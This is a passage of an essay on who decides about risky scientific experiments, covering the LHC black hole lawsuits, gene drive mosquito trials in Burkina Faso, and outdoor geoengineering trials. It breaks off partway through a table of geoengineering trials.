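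The Münster court rejected her main case in October 2012. It found "no evidence to doubt the correctness of these safety reports", meaning CERN's own, according to AFP's *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012). The German courts therefore did rule on the risk, but they deferred to the government's assessment, which had accepted the prevailing view among physicists. Germany's parliament had at least asked for its own paper, *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN* (Lübbert, 2008). Lübbert, a physicist in parliament's research service, examined the black hole question in June 2008 and revised the paper five days before the start-up.

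Germany's Constitutional Court left open whether the country must protect people from an international organisation to which it belongs. If it has no such duty, people in the member states have no court to turn to, however good their evidence.

### Johnson's tests for judges

Eric Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* argues that a better-prepared plaintiff could have got a hearing in the United States. CERN has no immunity there, and Johnson contends that an Illinois court would have jurisdiction because Fermilab, a laboratory near Chicago, handles much of the LHC's data. American judges can also forbid an activity simply because it is dangerous. In 1946 an appeals court ruled against a company whose coal mining might have caused a landslide onto a railway. The judges accepted that a slide was unlikely to hit a train but wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

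A judge who took the LHC case would still have had to decide whether the danger was real. When American judges decide whether to hear an expert, they usually consider whether other scientists accept the expert's theory and whether anyone can test it. But the LHC plaintiffs were accusing the scientific community of misjudging the risk, and the most direct test was to run the collider.

Cost-benefit analysis does not help much either. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, tried it on RHIC in the book *Catastrophe* (2004), using a value of $50,000 per life and a one in 10 million chance of disaster per year. Over ten years, with later amounts discounted, the calculation was:

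benefits − costs − (chance of disaster × loss)
= $2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − (1/1,000,000 × $500 trillion)
= −$100 million

By Posner's calculation, RHIC was not worth running, but he admitted he had plucked the benefits figure "out of the air". Johnson raised the yearly benefits from $250 million to $350 million and lowered the value of a life to $35,000, which changed the result to a gain of $1.1 billion. The method is useless to a judge if such small changes in the guesses reverse the answer.

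Johnson therefore proposes that judges should examine the conditions under which the scientists made their safety case. There are four things to look for:

- *Defects in the theory.* A judge should put less trust in a theory that is new or that physicists are still disputing. At the LHC, the safety argument about black holes had changed twice in nine years.
- *Mistakes in the work.* The more assumptions and steps an argument has, the more chances there are for error. It also matters where the data came from. Five of the eight white dwarfs in the LHC's safety case came from a single 2007 paper, whose authors probably never imagined that anyone would use it to judge the safety of the planet.
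- *Self-deception and group loyalty.* People who have spent their careers on a machine will find it hard to believe that it is dangerous, and colleagues may punish doubt. A judge can order a laboratory to hand over documents and can have its staff questioned under oath.
- *Self-interest.* A judge should ask who employs the reviewers and what they would lose if the project stopped. Johnson thinks that a drug company would face a huge scandal if it relied on a safety panel like CERN's.

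Johnson cites several incidents as evidence of group pressure. At a talk in August 2008, a colleague praised John Ellis, one of CERN's safety reviewers, for "very wisely" avoiding the word "probability", and Ellis replied, "Absolutely." CERN told its officials to call the chance of disaster zero, not very small. When the British astronomer Martin Rees put the risk at no more than one in 50 million, Ellis contacted him and obtained a statement that Rees had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk. Physicists had a reasonable motive for avoiding a number, because the public may mistake an upper limit for an estimate. But without a number, outsiders cannot argue about whether the risk is acceptable.

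Johnson suggests comparing what scientists say about their own experiments with what they say about other people's risks. The physicist Lisa Randall wrote that financial experts had ignored unlikely disasters and had conflicts of interest, but she was confident that the LHC experts were right. She admitted that she did not know how to deal with the limits of relying on experts. The comparison is useful for questioning a witness, but it is weak evidence about black holes because physicists' predictions have a much better record than economists'.

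A failure during the LHC's construction is evidence that careful reviewers can miss something basic. In 2007 a magnet unit broke during a test because its designers had overlooked what Fermilab's director called "some very simple balance of forces". Four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had missed the error. The engineers could fix the magnet, but if reviewers made a similar oversight about black holes, there might be nobody left to correct it.

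### Whether the tests would condemn all frontier research

Almost any frontier experiment involves new theory, complicated arguments and a small group of specialists who want it to go ahead. Nearly all such experiments might therefore fail Johnson's tests. The German constitutional judges similarly worried that opponents could stop any research project by inventing a warning to suit it. Johnson also sees this danger, and writes that judges who always chose caution would become "marionettes" for frivolous objectors.

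The objection is right if a judge uses Johnson's tests alone. In the formula from Ord and colleagues, the tests help to estimate P(not A), the chance that the safety argument is wrong, but not P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if it is wrong. A team with a strong bias and a bad safety argument might be building a harmless telescope. A judge should therefore first ask for a specific way in which the experiment could cause the disaster, and the German conditions for a serious warning would suit this purpose well. For most frontier experiments, the judge would never need to apply Johnson's tests. A judge might have needed them for the LHC if a competent plaintiff had started from the published papers on how it could make black holes.

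Johnson's test for shifting arguments also needs a correction. It counts the repeated changes to CERN's safety case against CERN, but the last change made the case stronger. CERN's physicists kept the argument from evaporation and added another that did not depend on it, although Johnson writes that CERN abandoned the first. A judge who penalised every revision would reward laboratories that never admit a mistake. Judges would do better to ask who found the gap in the old argument and whether the new one depends on more settled physics.

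The objection is also weaker if the judge orders a pause rather than a ban. If Wagner and Sancho had won in Hawaii, the government would only have had to write an environmental study. Johnson treats the final question as whether to stop the LHC and declines to answer it, but a judge could have ordered an independent check of the safety case. Soon after the launch, a faulty electrical connection damaged 53 magnet units, and the collider did not restart until November 2009. Outside physicists could have checked the calculations during those months without delaying any collisions.

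A court or outside board judging collider risk would have needed time and good witnesses. The residents who judged recombinant DNA in Cambridge had four months and heard able scientists on both sides. An American judge may have to hold a first hearing ten days after the defendant learns of the case, and the LHC's opponents had no comparable experts.

### Posner's board and Calogero's opposed teams

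Posner proposed a federal board that would review risky experiments and forbid any that posed an undue risk of catastrophe. The board could act before anyone sued, so nobody would need standing. Kennedy's 1963 memorandum had already given the president a veto over some federal experiments, but a permanent board could build up expertise and could forbid an experiment without needing a busy president's attention.

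The board would have had power over RHIC, which the US government owned, but it could not have stopped the LHC, because the United States could only have withheld its 9% share of the cost. The board would also have needed a definition of "undue". Posner's arithmetic shows how hard the word would be to define, so Congress would have done better to set a limit on risk in advance, as Kent proposed.

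Delay would probably be the board's largest cost. Posner guessed, generously, that RHIC produced benefits of $250 million a year. At that rate, holding a finished machine for six months would postpone about $125 million in benefits, while a review during construction would postpone almost none.

Francesco Calogero, a physicist who criticised RHIC's safety assessments, proposed using opposing teams like those Ord and colleagues recommend. A red team would argue that an experiment is dangerous, and a blue team would assess the danger. Employing ten physicists for a year at $200,000 each would cost $2 million, only about 0.2% of CERN's 2008 budget.

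The damage to the physicists' reputations might be a bigger obstacle. In his article on RHIC, Calogero thanked several colleagues without naming them, to avoid linking them to the view that the collider might be dangerous. A formal red team would help because its members would be assigned to argue for danger, so doing so would not look disloyal. They would still have to find work in the same small field afterwards, so the laboratory should not choose them or judge their performance.

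Mangano dismissed such proposals, and other defenders of the LHC asked why physicists would endanger their own children. Johnson replies that the question is whether physicists would accept a higher risk than other people would, since nobody accused them of wanting a disaster. The "comfortable margin" in the first Brookhaven report suggests that some would.

No board had the power to forbid the colliders, and neither Brookhaven nor CERN appointed a red team to argue that they were dangerous. Giddings and Mangano did part of a red team's work, but one of them worked for CERN. The plaintiffs in Hawaii and Germany in effect appointed themselves as a red team, but they lacked the training to find a flaw in the physics.

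The two proposals would work best together, because a red team has no power to stop the project, and a board that does still needs somebody to find the flaw. CERN could have had both without a new law or a court order, since its Council already had the power to refuse and could have appointed opposing teams in 2003, five years before the start-up.

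## Releasing gene drive mosquitoes

No reviewer or judge ever stopped a collider, but Burkina Faso's government shut down a genetically modified mosquito project a week after the insects were released. Two national agencies and an ethics committee had approved the release in July 2025. Those mosquitoes could do little lasting harm, but they were a step towards a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild species by itself and that nobody has a proven way to undo. As of late 2026, no organism with an engineered gene drive is known to have been released into the wild.

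### How a gene drive copies itself

A mosquito has two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and passes one of the two at random to each offspring. If only one parent carries a new gene, about half the offspring inherit it. Unless the gene helps its carriers, it tends to stay as rare as it began.

A gene drive gets around this rule. In the design most laboratories use, researchers insert a gene for a cutting enzyme, usually Cas9, and a gene for a guide molecule that tells the enzyme where to cut. They can add another gene that they want to spread, such as one that blocks the malaria parasite. The drive then works as follows:

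1. A mosquito inherits the drive on a chromosome from one parent and an ordinary chromosome from the other.
2. In the cells that become eggs or sperm, the enzyme cuts the ordinary chromosome at the matching spot.
3. The cell repairs the cut by copying the other chromosome, including the drive.
4. Both chromosomes now carry the drive, so nearly all the offspring inherit it, and the process repeats in them.

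The ideal case is easy to calculate. Assume that the copying never fails, that the drive does its carriers no harm and that mosquitoes mate at random. Let q be the share of gene copies at that spot that are still unmodified. An unmodified copy survives into the next generation only if its partner is also unmodified, because otherwise the drive converts it. The chance of that is q × q, so the unmodified share is squared each generation:

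q after n generations = (q at the start)^(2^n)

If the drive starts at 1%, q starts at 0.99, and the drive spreads like this:

| Generation | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of copies with the drive | 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% | 72% | 92% | 99.4% |

A malaria mosquito can grow from an egg to an egg-laying adult in a few weeks, so nine generations can take less than a year. The size of the release makes little difference. A drive that starts at one copy in a million needs only 14 generations beyond those nine to pass 99%. A few mosquitoes that escaped from a laboratory could therefore have much the same effect as a deliberate release, if they survived long enough to breed.

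A drive can spread a trait that destroys the population. In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London described one that disrupts *doublesex*, a gene that female mosquitoes need to develop normally. A female with one disrupted copy can still breed and pass on the drive, but a female with two cannot bite or lay eggs. The drive spreads while most carriers have one copy, and the population crashes once most females have two. In laboratory cages, it wiped out the mosquitoes within 7 to 11 generations.

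### What slows a drive in the wild

Cells sometimes repair the cut by joining the loose ends, without copying the drive. This can alter the target so that the enzyme no longer recognises it. If the altered gene still works, its carriers are immune to the drive and have more offspring than other mosquitoes, so resistance spreads. The Imperial group chose *doublesex* partly because the targeted stretch hardly varies in nature, which suggests that most changes to it are harmful. No resistance took hold in the cages, but a wild population is vastly larger, so it has many more chances to produce a mutation that blocks the drive and leaves the gene working.

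Harm to the carriers also slows a drive, though less than one might expect. Suppose a drive converts a fraction c of the ordinary copies it meets, and its carriers have a fraction s fewer offspring. While the drive is rare, the number of copies grows each generation by a factor of

(1 + c) × (1 − s)

In the ideal case, a rare gene drive doubles in frequency each generation. If the drive converts 90% of copies and carriers lose 30% of their offspring, its frequency multiplies by 1.9 × 0.7 = 1.33, so it still spreads. At that conversion rate, it fails only if carriers lose more than about 47% of their offspring.

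Deserts, seas and long dry seasons can hold a drive back by separating mosquito populations, but biologists know from fruit flies that such barriers may not last. During the 20th century, a natural piece of self-copying DNA called the P element spread through wild *Drosophila melanogaster* on every inhabited continent within a few decades. The flies are still common, which is mildly reassuring about self-spreading DNA in general but is weak evidence about a drive designed to make females sterile.

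Some gene drives are designed to spread only so far. In a daisy-chain drive, researchers split the machinery into several parts, each of which helps the next to copy itself. Nothing copies the first part, so it gradually disappears, then the next part stops spreading, and so on. A threshold drive spreads only where it already makes up a large share of the population, so if a few mosquitoes carrying it reached the next country, it would die out there. People could also remove it by releasing enough ordinary mosquitoes. The disadvantage of these designs is cost, because a health ministry might have to breed and release the mosquitoes repeatedly in thousands of villages. The appeal of an unlimited drive is that a poor country could release it a few times and it would then spread on its own.

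If a gene drive designed to spread without limit went wrong, scientists might release another to overwrite it, but the species would still be permanently altered. Distant countries could still refuse the technology after such a mistake, but the drive might already have spread to neighbouring ones.

### Esvelt's warnings about his own invention

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist now at MIT, was among the first to see that Cas9 could power a gene drive. In 2014 he, George Church and colleagues at Harvard published the idea before showing that it worked in an animal, and called for public discussion and regulation. Like the organisers of Asilomar, they warned about their own field, but at an earlier stage. Within months, two biologists in San Diego, Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier, had independently built a similar system in fruit flies. Researchers from competing groups, including Esvelt, Gantz and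 Bier, then jointly recommended that laboratories use more than one barrier against escape.

Esvelt later decided that the 2014 paper had been too optimistic in suggesting drives against invasive species such as rats. In 2017 he and Neil Gemmell, a geneticist in New Zealand, called that suggestion a mistake. They compared a drive with no built-in limit on its spread to a new invasive species, likely to reach every place where its host can live. Esvelt had also worked on a mathematical model in which even a drive that met genetic resistance would probably invade most connected populations, sometimes after the release of only a few animals. Resistance might keep a drive from lasting long enough to achieve its purpose but still let it cross borders.

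This result comes from a model, and nobody can test it in the wild without taking the risk it describes. But Esvelt stood to gain a reputation from the technology, so these warnings are harder to dismiss as self-serving. Esvelt has also treated malaria as a possible exception, a disease bad enough to justify an unlimited drive if the affected countries agree.

Esvelt also worries that an accident or unauthorised release might turn the public against the whole field for years, even if it did no ecological damage. As a made-up example, suppose such a scandal would set malaria work back by ten years. Spending an extra year on safeguards and public consent would then save time on average if it reduced the chance of a scandal by more than ten percentage points, so someone who wants to end malaria quickly might still choose the delay.

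### The release at Bana

In its 2016 report *Gene Drives on the Horizon*, a committee of the US National Academies found too little evidence to support releasing any gene drive organism, but thought the possible benefits justified laboratory research and tightly controlled field trials. The committee recommended testing in stages, which is difficult because a working drive may spread beyond the site of a small trial.

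Target Malaria, a research consortium with funding from the Gates Foundation, planned to avoid the problem by starting with mosquitoes that had no gene drive. Its partner in Burkina Faso, the state-run Research Institute in Health Sciences (IRSS), joined in 2012. On 1 July 2019, IRSS staff released genetically modified mosquitoes in the village of Bana, the first such release in Africa. Yao, who led the fieldwork, describes the release in *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa*. The team dusted 14,850 male mosquitoes, which do not bite, with coloured dye and released them in the centre of the village at about 5 p.m. About 6,400 were genetically modified to be sterile, and the rest were unmodified siblings for comparison.

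Over 20 days, collectors recaptured 527 of the males, or about 3.5%, mostly by sweeping nets through mating swarms. The team estimated that Bana had 28,000 to 37,000 wild male mosquitoes. The modified males died sooner and travelled less than their siblings, which matters because males that do badly in the wild are less able to spread a modification. The team kept collecting mosquitoes for seven more months and found none with the modification.

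That result is weak evidence about the safety of a gene drive, because sterile males leave no descendants and the modification could hardly have persisted. The trial trained staff, tested the counting methods and gave regulators a first case. But it could not show how a drive would spread or whether resistance would appear, because the researchers had left out the part that makes a drive irreversible. Experiments in large cages can provide some of that evidence, but the decision to release the first real drive will still depend heavily on models.

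### Whether the villages consented

Before the release, project staff spent years talking to people in Bana. They held meetings with different groups in the village and compiled a glossary in Dioula, a language widely spoken in the region, to explain words such as "gene". They then asked the village as a whole to agree to the release, and Yao writes that it did.

Zahra Moloo, a researcher with the ETC Group, which campaigns against gene drives, disputed this in an article for Project Syndicate. Moloo visited the area twice without Target Malaria's help. People with authority in the centre of Bana knew about the project and were hostile to the visitors. People on the outskirts, who lived well within the mosquitoes' range, spoke more freely but knew much less. In the nearby village of Nasso, the authorities had met Target Malaria and still had questions about possible harm. Several people Moloo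 met wanted the release halted until somebody had investigated the risks properly. Moloo also noticed that the project preferred words such as "engagement" and "acceptance" to "consent". Target Malaria replied that nobody could obtain consent from every person a release might affect.

Moloo was looking for objections, and a few interviews cannot show what most villagers thought. But one complaint Moloo reports, that the villagers got all their information about the project from Target Malaria, would be serious even if everyone in Bana had been enthusiastic. The residents who reviewed recombinant DNA research in Cambridge heard scientists on both sides. Bringing a critic to speak in Bana would have cost the project little.

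Target Malaria was right that individual consent is impossible for this kind of work. If everyone had a veto, no government could spray a marsh or chlorinate a water supply. The agreement of one village and a national regulator was arguably enough for releasing sterile males, but it would not be enough for a gene drive. Moloo points out that mosquitoes can travel on winds 40 to 290 metres above the ground, possibly for hundreds of miles, so the people at risk would include many who had never heard of Bana. Only governments could speak for so many people, but Burkina Faso's elected president lost power in a military coup in January 2022, and another coup that September brought Captain Ibrahim Traoré to power.

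### The approvals and the halt

The next step was a male-bias strain, whose released males could breed but would father almost only sons. Fewer females would mean fewer bites. The strain had no gene drive, so chance and natural selection should remove the modification over time, but it might last for some generations. That made the trial a little riskier than the one at Bana and also more informative.

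According to Target Malaria (2025), the National Biosafety Agency authorised the release on 11 July 2025, and four days later the National Environmental Assessment Agency gave a favourable opinion on an independent study of the environmental and social impact. The health research ethics committee also approved the trial, and the villages at the field sites agreed to it.

On 11 August the team released the males in the village of Souroukoudingan. *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025) puts the number at about 16,000. A week later, judicial police arrived at the institute in Bobo-Dioulasso and sealed its offices and laboratories as crime scenes. Officers searched people and vehicles in case anyone was "carrying mosquitoes in their pockets", according to minutes of a 26 August meeting between the researchers and the science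 minister. On 22 August the research ministry announced that it had ended all of Target Malaria's activities in the country. The scientists killed the mosquitoes in their insectary, and the government sent a team to spray insecticide in Souroukoudingan.

Spraying was a workable remedy because these mosquitoes had no gene drive. Killing 99% of 16,000 mosquitoes would leave 160, whose modification would fade away, whereas 160 with an efficient drive could start the spread again. The plan's caution therefore worked in one respect, since a government that changed its mind could still act on the decision, which it could not have done a week after releasing a real drive.

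### Why the government stopped it

The government never gave a full public explanation. In a statement quoted by APA News (2025), the ministry said that officials had sealed the facilities and would destroy the samples, and that technical services had dealt with the mosquitoes in the village. Patinvoh (2025), in *Burkina*, writes that the ministry gave no reasons. National Daily's *Burkina Faso halts Bill Gates–backed genetically modified Mosquito program*, however, reports that the authorities cited ethical and ecological concerns and national sovereignty. It also connects the decision to the military government's growing hostility to foreign-backed organisations, which seems plausible because the project had Gates Foundation money and laboratory partners in London.

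Ali Tapsoba of the Coalition for Monitoring Biotechnological Activities in Burkina Faso objected that the mosquito eggs came from Imperial College London and Italy, and that the project's final aim was to eliminate the insects with a gene drive. The coalition warned that a drive could wipe out a species and that its effects on health and ecosystems were unknown and "potentially irreversible". It wanted safer ways to fight malaria. These objections are mostly about a later stage of the project, which the researchers did plan to reach. People who oppose that stage may sensibly object to the earlier ones, especially if they suspect that each approval will make the next one easier.

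False claims also circulated. During a large dengue outbreak in 2023, social media users blamed Target Malaria's mosquitoes, although a different genus of mosquito carries dengue and the project had released nothing for four years. Others repeated the story that Bill Gates wanted to make Africans infertile. Ordinary news reports also contained errors. West Africa Weekly's *Burkina Faso Bans Gates-Backed GM Mosquito Experiments, Samples To Be Destroyed Nationwide* says 75,000 sterile males were released in August. That is more than four times Kupferschmidt's figure, and male-bias mosquitoes are not sterile. Nobody outside the government can tell how much the rumours influenced its decision. It would be unfair to group Tapsoba's coalition with the people spreading them, because its main objections do not depend on false beliefs about the mosquitoes.

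Target Malaria says that the IRSS team had obeyed national law since 2012 and stopped work when the authorities told it to. Jonathan Kayondo, who leads Target Malaria's work in Uganda, said in *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa’s malaria research* (Nakkazi, 2025) that the decision was a surprise because the researchers had gone through every approval and "were not operating illegally".

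### What the approvals were worth

The research ministry that ended the project supervises both the biosafety agency that had authorised it six weeks earlier and the state research centre that includes IRSS, the local developer that carried out the release. The ministry did not publish any fault in the biosafety agency's work when it closed the project. The environmental agency, which answers to a different ministry, had also given a favourable opinion, but this did not prevent the closure.

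If officials found a real danger between 11 July and 22 August, they should have published it, since other countries were planning similar work. If they found none, the scientific case had not weakened by the time of the police raid, and something else had changed. The approvals may still have been careful. Three bodies with relevant expertise saw no reason to refuse, and the trial was unlikely to hurt anyone. But the approvals did not bind the government, and they had not persuaded enough people to make closing the project politically damaging.

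A government stopped this project, whereas in most of the earlier cases reviewers had doubts but could not stop the builders. Critics can fairly say the country was exercising its right to refuse, but it did so poorly. The ministry set no conditions for resuming, so the researchers do not know what they would have to prove. There is also no sign that anyone asked the people of Souroukoudingan, who live with malaria and had agreed to the trial, whether they wanted the project to end.

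A public hearing before the decision might have made the approval more durable. Opponents could have questioned the scientists, a panel could have answered each objection in writing, and someone could have addressed the dengue rumour in front of the people who believed it. In Cambridge, even the mayor who had fought the laboratory voted to adopt the board's verdict. A military government might have ignored such a verdict, but it would have had to overrule a panel of its own citizens, which is harder than closing a foreign-funded laboratory.

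### What the treaties require

Gene drives can cross borders, so countries have also argued about them under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that nearly every country except the United States has joined. Many campaigners wanted a moratorium. In 2016, the treaty's members decided that their earlier call for a precautionary approach to synthetic biology "can also apply" to some gene drive organisms (Convention on Biological Diversity, *Synthetic biology*).

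They tried again in Egypt in November 2018. Intellectual Property Watch's *Gene Editing Divides UN Biodiversity Convention Members* (2018) reports that delegates still could not agree as the conference neared its end. The final decision, 14/19, was a compromise that calls on governments to consider releasing gene drive organisms, even for experiments, only after a scientifically sound, case-specific risk assessment and with measures in place to limit harm. Moloo's article says the decision also requires the "free, prior, and informed consent" of communities that might be affected. The actual wording is weaker. It applies "where appropriate", offers "approval and involvement" as an alternative to consent, and lets a government seek agreement without obtaining it, so a government could comply even if a village refused.

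According to Moloo, employees of Target Malaria sat on the official delegations of at least two African countries at that conference and argued against tighter limits. Governments need experts who understand the technology, but these experts were helping to write the rules for their own work.

According to Third World Network, an organisation critical of genetic engineering, experts advising the treaty's members raised concerns about uncertainty in the drives themselves, large gaps in knowledge of the places where they would spread, and the lack of any proven strategy for controlling them. The members responded with the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Additional voluntary guidance materials to support case-by-case risk assessments* (2024), which is meant to help countries assess gene drive organisms. In the same year, they asked for training in how to do so. The guidance and training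 could help a small biosafety agency that would otherwise depend on the applicant's own scientists, but countries are free to ignore the guidance.

Negotiators prepared the next decisions at meetings in Panama and Nairobi. The Panama talks produced a draft on risk assessment, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management of living modified organisms* (2025). During those talks, Third World Network argued that no country should block guidance that others wanted, because it was voluntary. The draft on synthetic biology, the Convention's *Synthetic biology* (2026), was less settled. In August 2026, it still had square brackets around the choice between adopting a plan for training and technology sharing and merely taking note of it, and even around the word "voluntary". Third World Network (2026) blamed a lack of time and wanted negotiators to separate hype from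 reality. O’Loughlin, writing for Target Malaria in *CBD SBSTTA-28*, saw both opportunities and challenges in the same talks.

The conference in Yerevan, Armenia, ended on 31 October 2026 with decisions on both subjects. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) announces the decisions without describing their terms, and focuses mostly on funding and nature targets. Whatever those terms are, the treaty has no regulator that can inspect a laboratory or forbid a release. National governments still decide whether to allow one, and a neighbouring country that objects has to rely on diplomacy.

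Conservationists have had a similar argument. In October 2025 the members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which include governments and private organisations, rejected a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species and adopted a policy on synthetic biology, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology*. Supporters of gene drive research welcomed the policy's case-by-case approach. The vote doesn't bind any government, but a moratorium would have given opponents in places like Burkina Faso a powerful endorsement.

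### What delay costs

In Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*, the mosquito biologist Fredros Okumu argues that African countries urgently need to test gene drives themselves and not reject them because of rumours. Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024. Africa had 95% of the burden, and about three-quarters of deaths there were among children under five. Bed nets, drugs and insecticides have saved millions of lives, but mosquitoes and parasites are becoming resistant to them. An invasive mosquito from Asia is also spreading the disease in African cities. In 2024 the world spent $3.9 billion on malaria, against a target of $9.3 billion.

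Suppose that a gene drive has an even chance of working, and that it would prevent a fifth of malaria deaths if it did. The expected cost of delaying it by a year is then

0.5 × 0.2 × 610,000 = 61,000 lives

Nobody knows the real probabilities, but waiting would do enormous harm even if these estimates were ten times too high. Waiting is not safe for a family in Bana, though opponents often describe it as the safe choice.

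The ecological risk of a release may be modest. The drives under development target a few closely related species out of more than 3,500 kinds of mosquito, and ecologists have not found a predator that depends on them. Insecticides have already eliminated malaria mosquitoes from some places, and they killed many other organisms too. Less obvious problems could matter more. Another mosquito might take over the vacant habitat, or a drive might suppress malaria for some years and then fail, after people had lost their partial immunity. A health ministry could prepare for such a failure by maintaining its supplies of nets and drugs, though funding those supplies is harder than committing to them.

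Gene drives have worked in cages, but nobody has yet shown that one keeps working in a wild population. Rosen (2026), in *Mosquitoes are a choice*, argues that the technology to eradicate mosquito-borne disease already exists and that people need only the courage to use it, which is premature for gene drives. Delay leads to more deaths only if it postpones the day when a drive is ready and a country accepts it. A year spent measuring how mosquitoes move between villages, or holding hearings, may not postpone that day.

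The halt in Burkina Faso brought none of these benefits, because the government destroyed the mosquitoes and ended the fieldwork. Nakkazi reports that researchers in Uganda working on their own modified mosquitoes had expected to build on data from Burkina Faso. They now face higher costs and may have to change their timetable and field studies.

Other groups are continuing to work on modified mosquitoes. Since 2024, the British company Oxitec has been releasing modified mosquitoes that carry no gene drive in Djibouti, to reduce the invasive species that Okumu describes. In Tanzania, scientists have engineered mosquitoes that hinder the growth of malaria parasites taken from infected local children. They reported in December 2025 that the modification could spread as a gene drive if they added an enzyme they had deliberately left out. The Tanzanian work all took place in a secure laboratory.

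A team led from the University of California has been preparing for a possible trial on São Tomé and Príncipe, an island country more than 200 kilometres off the coast of central Africa. Mosquitoes could still reach the mainland on a ship, a plane or a strong wind, so governments there would have good reason to ask for a say. But the country has only about 230,000 people, and its elected government could hold hearings on every inhabited island before deciding whether to accept the first gene drive mosquitoes.

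## Outdoor trials of geoengineering

The modified mosquitoes that Burkina Faso's government destroyed could do little lasting harm, and their opponents mostly feared the gene drive that might follow. The dispute over outdoor trials of geoengineering is similar. Geoengineering is deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate to counter global warming, and at full scale it could change the weather in every country. The trials so far have been tiny by comparison, and any effects on the air or sea soon faded. People mainly disagree about whether such trials commit society to full use.

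### How the techniques work and what happens if they stop

Stratospheric aerosol injection, the most prominent proposal, imitates large volcanic eruptions. Aircraft would spread particles in the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather, to reflect a little sunlight back into space. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so. Deliberate injection could start to lower the average temperature within months, according to *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026). Its regional effects are much harder to predict, and for some places climate models give conflicting results on whether rainfall would rise or fall.

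Marine cloud brightening applies the same idea at a lower altitude. Sprayers send fine sea-salt particles into low clouds, where extra droplets form around them and whiten the clouds. Ocean fertilisation instead removes carbon dioxide. In parts of the ocean, plankton grow slowly for lack of iron. If a ship adds iron, they multiply and absorb carbon dioxide, and some of that carbon may sink to the deep sea when they die.

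Reflecting sunlight offsets warming without removing its cause. If a large programme of putting reflective particles in the stratosphere stopped suddenly, the particles would fall out within a year or two and the offset warming would return quickly, which is called termination shock. Suppose the particles had gradually offset one degree of warming over 50 years. Without them, that warming would have averaged 0.02 degrees a year. If 0.8 of a degree returned in the first ten years after the programme stopped, the average would be 0.08 degrees a year, four times as fast. Farmers, forests and coral reefs would have far less time to adjust.

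The danger depends on how the programme ends. The particles last for months, so operators who lost their aircraft would have some time to replace them. Governments could also phase the cooling out over decades. A severe shock would probably require a long interruption, caused for example by a war or a political decision to stop at once. But the more warming a programme hid, the more dangerous it would be to abandon, so full-scale use could be very hard to reverse even though the particles eventually fall out of the sky.

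### Why people object to harmless trials

A small trial does not mask any warming, so stopping it cannot cause termination shock. In 2014, Harvard researchers proposed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), which would have released a few kilograms of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk. Talati, who sat on its review committee, points out that a typical plane flight releases more material. Pinatubo's cloud weighed five billion times as much as a three-kilogram release.

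Opponents of outdoor trials worry that each successful trial could make the next step politically harder to refuse. Many also fear that governments would use the prospect of cheap cooling as an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. Supporters reply that a trial can also show that a technique does not work, which would make full-scale use less likely.

The record so far gives little support to the idea that one trial leads inevitably to the next. But it is a poor test of that idea, because opponents or governments stopped most of the disputed trials before they could lead to others.

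### Who decided on the early trials

One trial weakened the case for the technique it tested. In January 2009 the German research ship Polarstern left Cape Town for LOHAFEX, a German and Indian experiment to spread about 20 tonnes of iron sulphate in the Southern Ocean. The year before, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity had asked governments to prevent ocean fertilisation except for small studies in coastal waters. Campaigners complained that LOHAFEX broke this agreement, and Germany's environment ministry agreed. The research ministry suspended the experiment while the ship was at sea, obtained outside scientific and legal assessments, and approved it about two weeks later. The iron produced a bloom of plankton, but small crustaceans ate much of it and little carbon sank.

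The German government had the power to refuse the trial and paused long enough to get advice. But the ministry that made the decision was also responsible for funding the research, and refusing would have been much easier before the ship sailed.

The SPICE project (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), funded by British research councils, planned to float a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump about 150 litres of water up a hose. The councils set up a stage-gate review, in which a panel had to be satisfied before they released money for the next stage. The panel met in June 2011 and had few worries about safety or the law, but it wanted the team to find out what the public thought and to consider where the research might lead. The councils postponed the flight that September.

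Matthew Watson, who led SPICE, cancelled the test in May 2012, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application by people connected to the project. The application created a possible conflict of interest, which a safety check of the hose would not have revealed.

Two months later, the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation, advised by the American businessman Russ George, released far more material without a government permit. It spread about 100 tonnes of iron-rich dust in the Pacific, west of the islands of Haida Gwaii in western Canada. The Indigenous village of Old Massett had voted to fund the project, hoping to revive its salmon fishery and sell carbon credits. Most people learned of it from newspapers in October, and Canada's environment ministry opened an investigation. Supporters pointed to large salmon catches the following year, but catches vary too much to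 tell from one release whether the iron caused them.

The villagers had therefore given a kind of consent, and they had a better claim to a say than most people. But they could not consent for everyone else who uses the Pacific, and the project still needed a check by someone with no stake in the salmon or the credits.

In 2024 the University of Washington and the nonprofit SilverLining began spraying sea salt from the deck of the Hornet, an aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, California. They wanted to measure how the particles spread, which matters for cloud brightening. Talati writes that the organisers had made sure the test was legal but launched a public engagement campaign only after it had started and the press had reported it. Officials and residents then discovered that they had not known its full scope. Alameda's city council paused the spraying and in June voted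 to end it, although independent studies had found no harm to health or the environment.

The council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had also ordered a pause in 1976, but residents there spent months questioning scientists on both sides before most of the work began. Alameda's council had to judge an experiment that was already under way and that its organisers had not properly explained.

| Trial | Material | Who decided | Result |
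|---|---|---|---|
| LOHAFEX, 2009 | About 20 tonnes of iron sulphate | German research ministry, with the ship at sea | Suspended, then approved |
| SPICE, 2011–12 | About 150 litres of water (planned) | Research councils, then the project leader | Postponed, then cancelled |
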